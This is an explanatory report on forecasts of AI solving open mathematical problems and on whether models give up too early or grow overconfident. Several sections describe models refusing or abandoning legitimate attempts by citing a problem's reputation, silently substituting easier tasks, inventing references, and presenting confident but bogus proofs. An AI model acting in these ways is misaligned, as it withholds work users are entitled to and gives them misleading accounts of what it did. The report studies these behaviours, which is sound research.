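The expert who proposed the 2-adic problem judged its difficulty well. The 2-adic numbers are a number system built around divisibility by powers of 2, and the problem asks for an explicit set of rules describing all the symmetries of their algebraic extensions. Mathematicians already had such a description for every odd prime. In Epoch AI's *The absolute Galois group of Q2*, the proposer wrote that the last major work dated from the 1980s, that the answer was "likely to be messy", and that he expected it to need no major new concepts. He thought this might make it a good target for AI. Epoch AI's *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of Q2* reports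 that on 9 June 2026 Claude Fable 5 generated the first solution that passed the checking program, and a full proof followed.

That forecast was based on what the solution would probably look like. A forecaster who knew only that the problem had been open for more than forty years would probably have given it a low chance.

### Problems withdrawn from the list

Epoch AI has withdrawn at least five problems because somebody had misjudged them. Two of these were not important enough: it removed one in March because no solution would have been publishable in its own right, and the hypergraph problem in July because "in hindsight" it was not notable enough. The hypergraph conjecture dated from 2019, so it could not have met the benchmark's current ten-year requirement.

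AI systems have solved both of these problems, and a problem may look less important once a machine has solved it. This makes it hard to tell an honest correction from hindsight bias. If the editors re-examined only solved problems, AI's successes would look systematically less impressive than they were. Ratings fixed in advance protect against this, and Epoch AI described the benchmark at its launch as essentially a preregistration of how interesting the problems were.

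The organisers withdrew the other three problems because of difficulties with checking solutions. One asked for a surface with many singular points, and another for a procedure that decides whether a knot can be undone by passing its string through itself once. The organisers concluded that their programs would miss too many correct solutions to either. They had rated the knot problem a breakthrough. The blogger extrasmall0, in *Moderately Interesting*, counted only three problems with that rating among the 15 listed in the spring. The third withdrawn problem asked for a counterexample in algebra, and the organisers lost confidence that one small enough to check existed.

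Failures on these three problems would have made AI look weaker than it was. The proof about ζ(5) shows that experts can also be right that a question is worth asking but wrong about how it will be solved. The problem asked for a particular kind of argument, modelled on Roger Apéry's 1979 proof for ζ(3), and the checking program accepted only that kind. The solution took another form, but Epoch AI counted it anyway.

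### Forecasts of AI's progress

The forecasting site Metaculus asked its users how many of these problems the benchmark would list as solved by AI on 1 May 2026 (*How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*). Together, the 118 forecasters gave a 29.3% probability to exactly two and 8.1% to more than two. That left about 63% for one or fewer, which was the correct answer.

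On the yes-or-no question of whether there would be at least two, the forecasters gave a 37% chance, and it did not happen. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.14, better than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. The forecasters were slightly optimistic, but a single question cannot show a bias. The first accepted solution to the 2-adic problem arrived less than six weeks after the deadline, and by early October AI, or people working with it, had solved at least five more problems. A 37% forecast for October would have been far too pessimistic.

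Metaculus users are not necessarily mathematicians. The editorial board's comments in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, from around the full launch in July 2026, are closer to expert forecasts. Romik predicted that AI would prove at least one dramatic new result within a year. This happened months before his deadline, when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution in September. The formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Clay Mathematics Institute discusses in its update on the prize problems, followed in November.

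He also expected that any breakthrough proofs that year would be fairly short and would lean heavily towards counterexamples and rare objects. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, his example of a result the benchmark could not cover, is neither, because the hypothesis is about infinitely many zeros of a function. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI proved in October that Catalan's constant, the sum 1 − 1/3² + 1/5² − ..., is irrational, which is not a counterexample or a rare object either. These two exceptions suggest that he was too cautious about what kinds of proof AI would find, though they do not refute a prediction about a general tendency.

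Bloom expected solutions to arrive in batches, with long quiet periods between them, as each new model made new classes of problem tractable. Litt expected a run of mostly easy solutions over the following months and years, then a lull. Solutions have arrived in batches, but it is too early to judge the predicted lulls. Neither gave a probability, which is typical of expert comment, so their calibration can't be scored.

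### When theorists expected an answer to P versus NP

In 2002 William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, asked 100 people, mostly theorists, when somebody would resolve P versus NP. Five named a date before 2010, another 12 named the 2010s and 13 named the 2020s. In all, 62 expected an answer before 2100. The problem was still open in November 2026, so at least the 17 who named dates before 2020 were too optimistic.

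As a group, the respondents did better than those 17 errors suggest. Hisano and Sornette fitted a constant rate of 0.01 a year to famous conjectures, and that rate can be applied from 2002.

| Period | Theorists expecting an answer | Chance at the constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2019 | 17% | 16% |
| By the end of 2099 | 62% | 62% |

The match is partly luck, because the share of people naming a date is not a probability, and leaving out respondents who gave no date would raise both shares. Still, the theorists were far more cautious than the 2010 *New Scientist* forecast, which gave even odds of an answer by 2024. Only 30 of the 100 theorists had expected an answer before 2030.

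A poll on one problem can't test calibration in the usual sense, because all the answers share one outcome. If a proof appeared next year, the 17 would still have been wrong, and the people who named the 2020s would look prescient, though they may have known no more than the others. Gasarch repeated the poll in 2012 and 2019, but the respondents were forecasting the same event.

### Why experts misjudge difficulty

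Bloom writes in his comments on the benchmark that mathematicians have often been wrong about how difficult a problem was, and often learned this from a surprisingly simple proof. One reason is that they infer that a problem is hard from the failure to solve it. A problem that has been open for fifty years can seem to have had fifty years of work put into it, even if hardly anybody has tried it.

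A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a judge knows nothing about a problem and treats every chance of success per attempt, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. After *n* independent failures, the judge's estimate for the next attempt should be

$$P(\text{next attempt succeeds}) = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 25% after two failures, 8% after ten and 2% after fifty. A judge who assumes fifty attempts when there have been only two will underestimate the chance by a factor of 13. The rule also treats attempts as independent, which they seldom are, because people trained in the same field try the same methods first. Ten failures with one method may be little more informative than one, and they are even weaker evidence about a solver that would try something else.

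The 2-adic problem fits this explanation. *Two notable AI math results recently* quotes a mathematician who called it "basically attention-bottlenecked", meaning that it lacked people willing to work on it. Many entries on Bloom's list of Erdős problems were similar. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on the list changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, though people had solved some of them years earlier and nobody had noticed. Such problems may have had almost no failed attempts.

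A problem's reputation for difficulty can also keep people from working on it. Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math*, written while the Riemann hypothesis was still open, describes the problem as so unapproachable that most serious mathematicians would never try to make progress on it, because they would consider the effort a waste of time. That may be a sensible choice for each of them, but every year without a solution then adds to the problem's reputation, even if few people spent the year trying.

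Failed attempts are still some evidence that a problem is hard. Some problems on the list have had 50–100 serious attempts, and a judge should give those a lower chance of being solved than a conjecture no one has worked on. The number of attempts and the variety of methods tried are more informative than the problem's age. Surveys such as Epoch AI's record the number of attempts, but papers and problem lists usually give only the year the problem was posed.

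### Experts and models on the same questions

Few studies have asked experts and models the same questions. People did better than GPT-4o on CUSP's questions, though they may have known more. Specialists did worse than a trained model at picking the better of two research ideas, but the test covered only 45 pairs. Specialists and models were about equally accurate at predicting laboratory results, but only the specialists could tell which of their predictions to trust.

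None of these comparisons involves open problems in mathematics, where the evidence on models' self-forecasts is most detailed. Khaitan and colleagues collected probabilities from a model but not from geometers, and Epoch AI asked mathematicians for time estimates but not for the probability that AI would succeed. To test whether experts would also make a 50-point error, researchers could ask both models and mathematicians how likely a named system is to solve each problem on a fixed budget, before anyone runs it.

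## Whether the record of failed attempts makes models give up too early

Corpus pessimism could affect what a model does as well as what it forecasts. A model that has read many accounts of failed attempts on a conjecture might try briefly, cite those failures and stop. Its low expectations would then be partly self-fulfilling, since an agent that stops after two minutes will rarely prove anything difficult. Mathematicians who use models often describe this behaviour, but a model can also stop early for reasons unrelated to a problem's reputation.

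### Why a model might stop

The simplest explanation is that models imitate papers, which usually follow the statement of a famous conjecture with a survey of partial results. A model trained to continue text will typically answer with a similar survey, even if it could do more. For *ResearchMath-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) read 100 responses by open-weight models to research-level problems taken from papers and problem lists. In 25 of them, the model made no real attempt. In 21 of those, it listed related work and declared the problem open, and in the other four it substituted an easier task without saying so. Most problems in the collection are open, so the declaration was often true, but the models had not been asked for it.

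Training that rewards admitting ignorance could have a similar effect. Suppose a model earns one point for a correct proof and nothing for admitting that it has none, and loses *c* points for a wrong proof. If *q* is the probability that its proof is right, submitting the proof pays only when

$$q > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The threshold is 50% when *c* = 1 and 80% when *c* = 4. This rule applies to what the model submits and need not shorten the search, because a model can use its whole budget and then admit failure. Admitting failure more often need not mean solving fewer problems either. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025), training a small model for truthfulness raised the share of problems it declined from 5.9% to 11.8% on a mixture of puzzles and competition mathematics, while its share of correct answers rose from 41% to 60%.

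A model may also stop to save effort. Most users want a quick answer, and computing time costs money, so developers have reason to discourage long work that seems unlikely to succeed. If *h* is the chance that another hour produces a proof, *V* is the value of the proof and *k* is the cost of the hour, it makes sense to continue while

$$hV > k$$

A model shows corpus pessimism only if what it has read makes its estimate of *h* too low. A model trained to save time would stop just as early even if its estimate were accurate.

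Models' stated forecasts do not show that *h* is too low. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra expected to solve 62% of its chosen geometry conjectures but solved 10%, and the late dates in CUSP are about what a calibrated forecaster would have given. The evidence for corpus pessimism therefore comes mainly from how models behave when asked to solve a problem.

### Two prompts that led to proofs

The cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s, is that every graph without a bridge has a collection of cycles that together use each edge exactly twice. A cycle is a closed loop in the graph, and a bridge is an edge whose removal splits a connected part of the graph in two. In July 2026 OpenAI announced a proof by GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and published its instructions to the model in *Prompt used for "A proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"*. These instructions changed several things at once.

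| Instruction | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Do not answer that the conjecture is open | Whether the model can stop by citing its status |
| Assume that a complete proof exists | Belief that the problem is solvable, and which side to work on |
| Spend at least eight hours before giving up | Effort |
| Use up to 64 agents at once | Computing power |
| Keep several incompatible approaches alive | Search strategy |
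| Have other agents attack every candidate proof | Error checking |

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, described most of the prompt as scaffolding to make the model put in the necessary effort (Howlett, 2026, *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*). The prompt set a minimum of eight hours, but the run took just under an hour with 64 agents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. The minimum may still have mattered if the model would otherwise have stopped in the first few minutes.

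Besides giving the model confidence, the assumption that a proof exists settled whether to look for a proof or a counterexample, and the choice happened to be right. The same instruction for a false conjecture would have set all 64 agents looking for a proof that does not exist. OpenAI's document contains only the prompt, so it doesn't show whether the model would have succeeded without these lines, or how many other conjectures models have failed to resolve when given similar instructions.

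The prompt for Erdős problem 1196 was much shorter. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Erdős gave each set a score, the sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) over its members *a*, and conjectured that the maximum score approaches 1 when all the members are very large. In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, obtained a proof from GPT-5.4 Pro with a single prompt.

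When Price gave the model the Erdős problem, Price also told it not to search the internet, described the task as a test of how well it could craft original proofs, and asked for a full proof or disproof. The model then worked for 80 minutes. A commenter posted the chat in *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, a Hacker News thread opened by pr337h4m. The chat contradicts Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), which reports that Price entered the problem "without other information".

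A test usually has an answer, so this description implied that the problem was solvable. Barring web search also kept the model from looking up the problem's status. Terence Tao says in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves, which included a slight wrong turn at the start. GPT-5.4 Pro used a formula that was well known in related areas. A search could have led it to the standard approach, so the ban may have helped more by keeping it away from other people's methods than by keeping it away from their pessimism. Nobody seems to have tested this by running the prompt with and without the ban.

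Price also told the magazine that he sometimes gives Erdős problems to models to see what happens. As with the cycle double cover prompt, the number of failed attempts with the same wording is unknown.

Besides these two cases, there are many reports of models avoiding the work. Howlett writes that mathematicians often find a model trying to "wriggle out" of a new proof by noting that people have failed. In a Hacker News discussion started by mNovak, one user said that models had refused to attempt P versus NP because it was too hard. Another had asked ChatGPT 5.5 how likely its successor was to settle the cycle double cover conjecture with a three-page proof. It answered that the chance was close to zero, but the proof had just appeared. The forecast was far off, but the probability should have been low for an event defined by a particular model, problem and proof length. People are also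 more likely to report a refusal than a model that attempted the task.

### How soon agents stop, and what more time achieves

Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, measured both how early agents stop and what they would have found by continuing. The researchers gave seven models 40 mathematical problems that were open at the start of 2026 but had since been solved, and removed lines that revealed a problem's status. Each attempt was limited to three hours without internet access, and only a Lean proof counted.

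Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna gave up on most problems within minutes, with median attempts lasting 0.3 to 4.1 minutes out of 180. In separate runs, whenever the agent stopped, the researchers resumed its session and told it how much of the budget remained.

| Model | Solved of 40, free to stop | Solved of 40, resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 7 |
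| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 2 |
| Kimi-K3 | 2 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 |

The three models that stopped earliest went from 2 solutions in 120 attempts to 13, so stopping early had lost them a solution in about 9% of attempts. This is the best available measurement of premature stopping, but it probably overstates the loss on a typical open problem, because somebody had solved every problem on the list within the year. Also, counting the runs with a library of earlier literature, 44 of the seven models' 53 solutions were to the same three problems, which people had solved with short constructions.

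The experiment provides less evidence about why the agents stopped. A problem's reputation is unlikely to explain all of the stopping, since the models saw no label, although they could have recognised a well-known conjecture from its statement. Reputation also does not easily explain the differences between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B ran in the same agent software, and both developers presumably trained on much the same mathematical literature, but one model usually stopped within minutes and the other usually worked until the limit. Later training, which teaches a model how to behave as an agent, could easily produce such a difference.

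When resumed, the models also learned only that they had time left, which gave them no new reason to think a problem was solvable. The additional solutions therefore show the value of more work, not of more confidence. However, most of Claude Sonnet 5.5's resumed attempts stalled with the agent repeating that no progress was possible, which does look like pessimism.

Son and colleagues tested an instruction that requires a committed attempt at the original problem and a list of unresolved steps. They had one open-weight model answer 500 problems with and without it. The instruction cut the share of responses with no real attempt from 22% to 0%, and the share with invented references from 38% to 7%. They did not compare how many answers were correct. In a larger sample of responses written under the same instruction, two judging models rated only about 4% as correct. At that rate, 22 more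 attempts per hundred problems would add about one correct answer and 21 wrong or incomplete ones.

They also searched the responses of eight open-weight models for phrases such as "dead end" and "cannot solve". These appeared in 17% of responses to the collection's mostly open problems, 28% of responses to a set of research-level questions with known answers, and 10% of responses to competition problems. If a problem's open status were the main trigger for these phrases, the rate should have been highest in the collection. The comparison is rough, because a plain statement that a problem is open would not have matched any of the phrases.

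*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* reports that models drifted from solving problems to reading about them. In the first round of attempts on its 200 conjectures, the median response made 18 calls to a web search tool, and some responses focused more on the literature than on the problem. For later rounds, the researchers removed web search and told the models not to stop because a problem was labelled open. The second round produced proposed solutions to 26 of the 118 remaining conjectures, and the third to 17 of the remaining 92. But each round also used a stronger model and supplied the earlier attempts, so these gains cannot be credited to the new instructions.

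The same project suggests that models' stated judgments may be too pessimistic. A language model had scored how viable a near-term solution to each conjecture was. The mean score was 0.34 for conjectures that the solving models then claimed to prove and 0.26 for those they left unresolved. For about half of the 200 conjectures, a proposed solution passed the models' own review, so if the scores were probabilities, they were too low. However, the scores did not refer to a particular solver or budget, and no expert checked the solutions.

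### Changing only the message

A direct test would keep the task fixed and change only what the model is told about its chances of success. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues did this in *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) with 1,305 small tasks, including programming, summarising and creative writing. They placed one of ten short messages, or none, before each task. One message told the model that the task was probably too difficult for it, that its effort would make no real difference, and that there was no point in trying hard. Others promised money, threatened a loss or offered encouragement. The five models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, were from 2024 or earlier.

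A language model graded the answers on quality, effort and other traits. Messages calling the task futile or meaningless each lowered effort, overall performance and answer length in every model. When the models could choose between two tasks, they strongly avoided one described as futile. Encouraging messages had mixed effects across models, and where they helped, they raised apparent effort more than quality. The threat of losing money worked more consistently than the promise of earning it.

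This shows that a discouraging sentence can make a model do worse at something it is able to do. It is weaker evidence about what the model believes, because "no point in trying hard" is close to an instruction, and a model trained to follow instructions may have complied. The difference between the effects of discouragement and encouragement also may not hold for open problems. On a routine summary, a model probably already works about as hard as is useful, so encouragement can't help much. An agent that stops after two minutes of a three-hour budget has far more room to improve.

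Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, came closer to changing only the label. They gave seven open-weight models 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 altered versions made unsolvable by missing or contradictory information, along with increasingly strong hints that a problem might be unsolvable. With these hints, the models correctly rejected many more of the unsolvable problems but seldom rejected the solvable ones.

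A false hint that a problem was unsolvable therefore did little harm here. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to detect whether a problem was solvable and whether the model would call it solvable. On the unsolvable problems, the hints mostly changed what the models said and seldom changed the internal signal of whether the problem was solvable. For Gemma 4 31B, the strongest general hint changed only the verbal signal in 55% of cases and only the internal signal in 8%.

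The result may not apply to research. In this experiment, "unsolvable" meant defective, not open, and the models could refute a false hint by solving a problem of at most olympiad or college difficulty. Solving an open problem would not refute the statement that it had been open for fifty years. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Solved and Unsolved Problems in Graph Theory* (2026) compares a solved problem with an open one. The model proved the solved one, tried the open one and did not claim to have settled it. But these were two different problems, so the label was not the only difference.

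No published experiment appears to have given models the same research problems labelled differently, for example as open, recently solved or solvable, with everything else held constant. The 110 recently solved problems in *OpenFrontiers* would suit such a test, because a researcher could truthfully tell one copy of a model that a problem had stood for decades and another copy that somebody had just solved it. The researcher could run the test once with copies that can stop when they like and once with copies that must all use the same budget. If the label mattered only when the copies could stop, it would be affecting persistence and not the choice of method.

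Such a test would need about 430 attempts under each label to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the solve rate from 5% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level. A handful of successful prompts therefore cannot settle the question.

A model that works longer on problems labelled "recently solved" may be responding sensibly, because the label is evidence that a solution is within reach. The model shows corpus pessimism only if it cuts its effort by more than the difference in labels justifies. The experimenters could check this by making the model continue after it gives up and counting the solutions it finds.

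### When the experts were wrong

Models learn from a literature that is sometimes misleading. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that a carefully scaled grid is essentially the best way to arrange *n* points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Most experts agreed, and over eight decades they spent more effort trying to prove the conjecture than trying to refute it. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a better arrangement by building a more elaborate lattice in a higher dimension and projecting it onto the plane.

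In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood says that belief in the conjecture probably limited human progress. She thinks the experts who studied the solution would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one, though that is easier to say in hindsight. Several of them also noted that a proof would have been richer than a counterexample, so people may have preferred to seek a proof even if they had doubts.

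The case is mixed evidence for corpus pessimism. The model had presumably been trained on the literature, which was wrong, but it did not adopt the prevailing view. OpenAI had asked whether Erdős was right, which left both answers open. Models have gone against other conjectures too. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 October results.

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, says that if the Jacobian determinant of a polynomial map is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map reverses it. The determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. Several published proofs of the conjecture turned out to be wrong. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* lists the conjecture's disproof among the past year's AI results. The counterexample is in three dimensions, and adding variables that the map leaves unchanged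 extends it to every higher dimension. It does not settle the two-dimensional case.

Failed proofs are what one would expect if a statement is hard to prove, but also if it is false. Suppose a mathematician is 90% sure that a conjecture is true, and thinks that the known attempts would have had a 50% chance of proving it if so. After they have all failed, the probability that it is false should rise from 10% to

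$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.50} \approx 18\%$$

A model that treats failed proof attempts only as a sign of difficulty may give up when it should switch to looking for a counterexample. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is also much easier to check than a long proof. A reader can check it by computing one determinant and, for instance, confirming that the map sends two given points to the same place.

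The consensus behind the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses was of a different kind, because many results about the limits of other algorithms depended on them. The Anthropic model that refuted them had been assigned a different problem, so we can't tell from this case whether their reputation would have discouraged it from trying to refute them.

The 3SUM result also shows that a consensus can be wrong by only a small margin. Ignoring constant factors, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 reduces the running time by a factor of *n*^0.0008, which is about 1.1% for a million numbers. It would still have been good advice to tell a programmer not to expect a usefully faster method.

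Sutherland offers a reason why some of these reputations are undeserved. He told Howlett that once people call a problem hard, experts and students may spend less time on it, which makes the difficulty a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose each serious attempt at either of two problems has a 5% chance of success. If one gets an attempt every year, the chance that it is still open after 40 years is 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%. If the other has a reputation for being hard and gets an attempt every ten years, the chance is 0.95⁴, or 81%. Both would appear in the training data as problems that had been open for 40 years, but the second would have had only four serious attempts.

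The cycle double cover proof fits this account, since it combined methods people had already tried and needed surprisingly few new ideas. Sutherland expects more such "hard" problems to have easy solutions. But the examples will probably overstate how common such problems are, because AI companies search the literature for conjectures their models can solve, and the ones with short proofs appear first.

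### When stopping is the right choice

Most judgments that a problem is hard have held up against the new systems so far. OpenAI's October results settled questions from fewer than a tenth of the roughly 4,000 problems it had posed. A model that declined all 68 Erdős problems in Bloom's selection would have been right about GPT-6 Astra's prospects on 66 of them. P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, so the models that refused to attempt it were at least right about the likely result.

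The newest models may no longer need to be told to keep going. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. But Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of the results, so the unreleased prompts may have contained the same kind of encouragement as the cycle double cover prompt.

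On problems without a reputation for difficulty, models have more often made the opposite mistake of not giving up when they should. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers of First Proof, says in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* that a model will produce a confident solution 90% of the time. Another mathematician who reviewed the attempts in February 2026 found most of them bogus. Models in the arithmetic puzzle experiment also kept trying when they should have given up. Corpus pessimism would predict this contrast, since the First Proof questions had no published history of failure. A simpler explanation also fits, which is that models readily write something that looks like an answer and avoid long work whose result they cannot fake.

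Forbidding a model to stop until it has a complete proof can make false proofs more likely, because overlooking a gap lets it finish. This is presumably why OpenAI's prompt assigned other agents to attack every candidate proof. By contrast, the first-round instructions in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* describe a claimed proof with a gap as "far worse than an honest UNRESOLVED". Someone who can check proofs easily, for example in Lean, can reasonably push a model harder than someone who has to read every attempt.

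More time also helps little if the model spends it on the wrong approach. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026) describes agents that worked on one problem for eight hours without success. After an intervention made them list the different levels at which they could attack the problem, they found an elementary proof within fifteen minutes. For that problem, stopping the first approach much sooner would have been better. In a log of an agent's work, giving up on a method is easy to confuse with giving up on the problem, but only giving up on the problem is a sign of pessimism about it.

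Whether a model should attempt a problem depends above all on its budget. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem took 880,000 agent-hours, by the figures in TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). That is nearly 300,000 times the three hours available to a single agent in *OpenFrontiers*. An agent with three hours would have been right to decline the problem in August 2026, even though OpenAI was right to try it with a far larger budget.

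Papers that describe a problem as hopeless almost never state a budget, and their assessments usually assume human methods. A model that only repeats those assessments will give the same answer whether it has $300 or $10 million to spend. An easy first check would be to ask a model about the same problem at several budgets. If it has estimated its own chances, it should become more likely to attempt the problem as the budget grows.

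## Whether the record of published successes makes models overconfident

Only a small part of the research writing in a model's training data calls a problem hopeless, and most papers report something that worked. Journals prefer positive results, researchers often don't write up experiments that found nothing, and a failed attempt at a proof usually leaves no text at all. A model that estimated the chance of success from the share of successes in its training data would therefore be too optimistic. This is one of several possible explanations for why models predict that they will solve far more open problems than they do.

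### How a 10% success rate can look like 60%

The distortion is easiest to measure by comparing standard papers with Registered Reports, which are studies a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites such a comparison in psychology by Scheel and colleagues. Of 152 standard papers, 96% reported a positive result, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Selection by journals may not account for the whole difference. Researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses, and in standard papers they can try several analyses and report the one that worked.

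Many null results never reach a journal. Franco and colleagues followed experiments run through TESS, a programme that tests social scientists' ideas on a representative panel of Americans. According to Lee, researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) reports from the same study that researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up a strong result than a null one.

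Suppose 100 of 1,000 research projects succeed, and researchers publish 90 of the successes and 60 of the 900 failures. Then 60% of the 150 papers report a success, although only 10% of the projects succeeded. As with the preprints about open problems, the size of the distortion depends on *r*, how many times more likely a success is to be published than a failure. In this example, *r* is 13.5. The two studies imply different values of *r*.

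| Basis for *r* | *r* | How a true rate of 10% looks |
|---|---|---|
| Write-up rates in TESS | 2.8 | 24% |
| The example above | 13.5 | 60% |
| Standard papers against Registered Reports | 31 | 77% |

The first row leaves out any further selection by journals, so it is probably too low. The last row attributes the whole difference between the two formats to selection, so it is probably too high. A distortion from 10% to 60% is within this range.

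Failures can also be published as successes. Lee cites a review of 82 articles that applied machine learning to the equations of fluid flow. Of these, 93% claimed to beat standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims relied on a weak baseline, leaving about 16 articles that claimed to beat a strong one.

Chauhan measures the distortion differently, with a "null result gap", the share of published hypotheses that papers present as successful minus the share that hold up. For psychology, the rough estimate is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. The measure doesn't work well for open problems in mathematics, because nearly every published theorem is true. The gap there is close to zero even if nine in ten attempts at a proof fail and leave no record.

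A model trained on a biased sample won't necessarily make biased forecasts. Papers also report failure rates. Lee, for example, puts the rate at over 90% for drug candidates that enter clinical trials. Models have presumably been trained on such figures, along with a large literature on publication bias. Whether they correct for the bias is an empirical question, and Lee says the claim that models inherit it still needs testing.

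### Do models expect too many positive results?

Lee proposes giving models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and asking how likely each was to succeed. Trials suit this purpose because a public registry lists them whether or not they go well. In the closest published test, *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four models whether each of 675 late-stage cancer trials would run to completion. Of these trials, 75.4% did, but the models' average forecasts were all lower, ranging from 65.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 71.4% for GPT-5.5.

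This is the opposite of what corpus optimism predicts, but a completed trial can still show that the drug doesn't work. In the larger set of trials from which Fezzi drew the 675, sponsors cited lack of efficacy or futility for only 16% of the trials they stopped.

The models had also memorized many of the trials. Given only a trial's design, they returned its exact registry number in 43% to 69% of cases. Their recall of outcomes was biased towards failure. Depending on the model, 30% to 53% of the trials recalled as stopped had in fact finished. On 136 trials whose outcomes became final after GPT-5.5's training cutoff, the four models' AUROC was only 0.57 to 0.72.

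Biology provides a test with more direct outcomes. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models hypotheses such as that a drug lowers a gene's activity in a cancer cell line. They showed the models results from up to 16 other experiments, most of them related, and asked for the probability that an experiment testing the hypothesis directly would support it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.75. But their probabilities were generally too low, and their Brier scores were not significantly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

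Here too the base rate is artificial, because Igoe and colleagues chose the hypotheses so that experiments supported exactly half of them. If most drugs do not affect most genes, a low starting estimate would be sensible in a real laboratory. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but worsened their ranking. Either way, the models did not behave as if most hypotheses succeed.

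Every model without special training on the task overreacted to evidence, changing its probability by more than the new result justified. The worst, a small open model, made changes about eight times too large. This suggests that a model could start with a cautious estimate for a conjecture and still become overconfident by raising it much too far after one encouraging step, whatever it had learned from the literature about success rates.

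Simulations of psychology experiments look more like overconfidence learned from published successes. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, had three models play the participants in 156 published experiments. In 68% to 83% of the cases where the original study found no significant effect, the simulated participants produced one. The simulated effects were also two to three times as large as those in the human studies.

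However, simulated participants may differ from one another less than people do. A standardised effect size divides the difference between two groups by the spread within them. Cutting the spread to a third would roughly triple a small effect without changing the difference, and would make weak effects significant. Cui and colleagues mention cleaner data as a possible reason. Their models also acted out the experiments rather than forecasting the results.

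GPT-4 predicted the relative sizes of experimental effects well in one test. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes this test, by Hewitt and colleagues, in which GPT-4's predictions for TESS experiments had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. The correlation was similar for unpublished studies, so the model was not just recalling papers. But the correlation would be the same if every predicted effect were three times too large, so GPT-4 could still have overestimated the effects.

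A model can also score higher on a test drawn from published papers if it shares their bias. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments from the economics literature. If that literature favours positive results, a model that also favours them will look more accurate than it would on all the experiments economists have run, including unpublished ones.

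Models also seldom suggest that an effect might not exist. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, gave 26 models the research puzzles from 121,640 preprints and asked for hypotheses. The original authors had proposed a null hypothesis, such as that a treatment has no effect, in 0.8% of the preprints, and every model did so much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the original authors had proposed one, no model did.

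That finding may not indicate overconfidence. If 99.2% of papers propose a positive hypothesis, a model that always gives the most typical answer will never propose a null one. It could still correctly estimate that half of its hypotheses are false, because proposing a hypothesis to test doesn't involve stating how likely it is to be true.

### Forecasting which findings replicate

A replication repeats a published study with new data, and its organisers normally report the outcome either way. Aarhus University's *Replicability under the microscope* describes a project in which researchers tried to replicate findings from 164 published studies in the social and behavioural sciences and succeeded for roughly half. A forecaster who took the literature at face value and gave every claim a 96% chance of replicating would have a Brier score of about 0.46, far worse than the 0.25 for always answering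 50%.

The Center for Open Science, a US research organisation, launched the Predicting Replicability Challenge in 2025. Teams used automated methods, not necessarily language models, to score each claim from 0 to 1 on how likely it was to replicate. The results below are for each team's best system. The last column shows how much more often claims scored in the top fifth replicated than claims scored in the bottom fifth.

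| Round | Claims | Replicated | Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | Highest fifth minus lowest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
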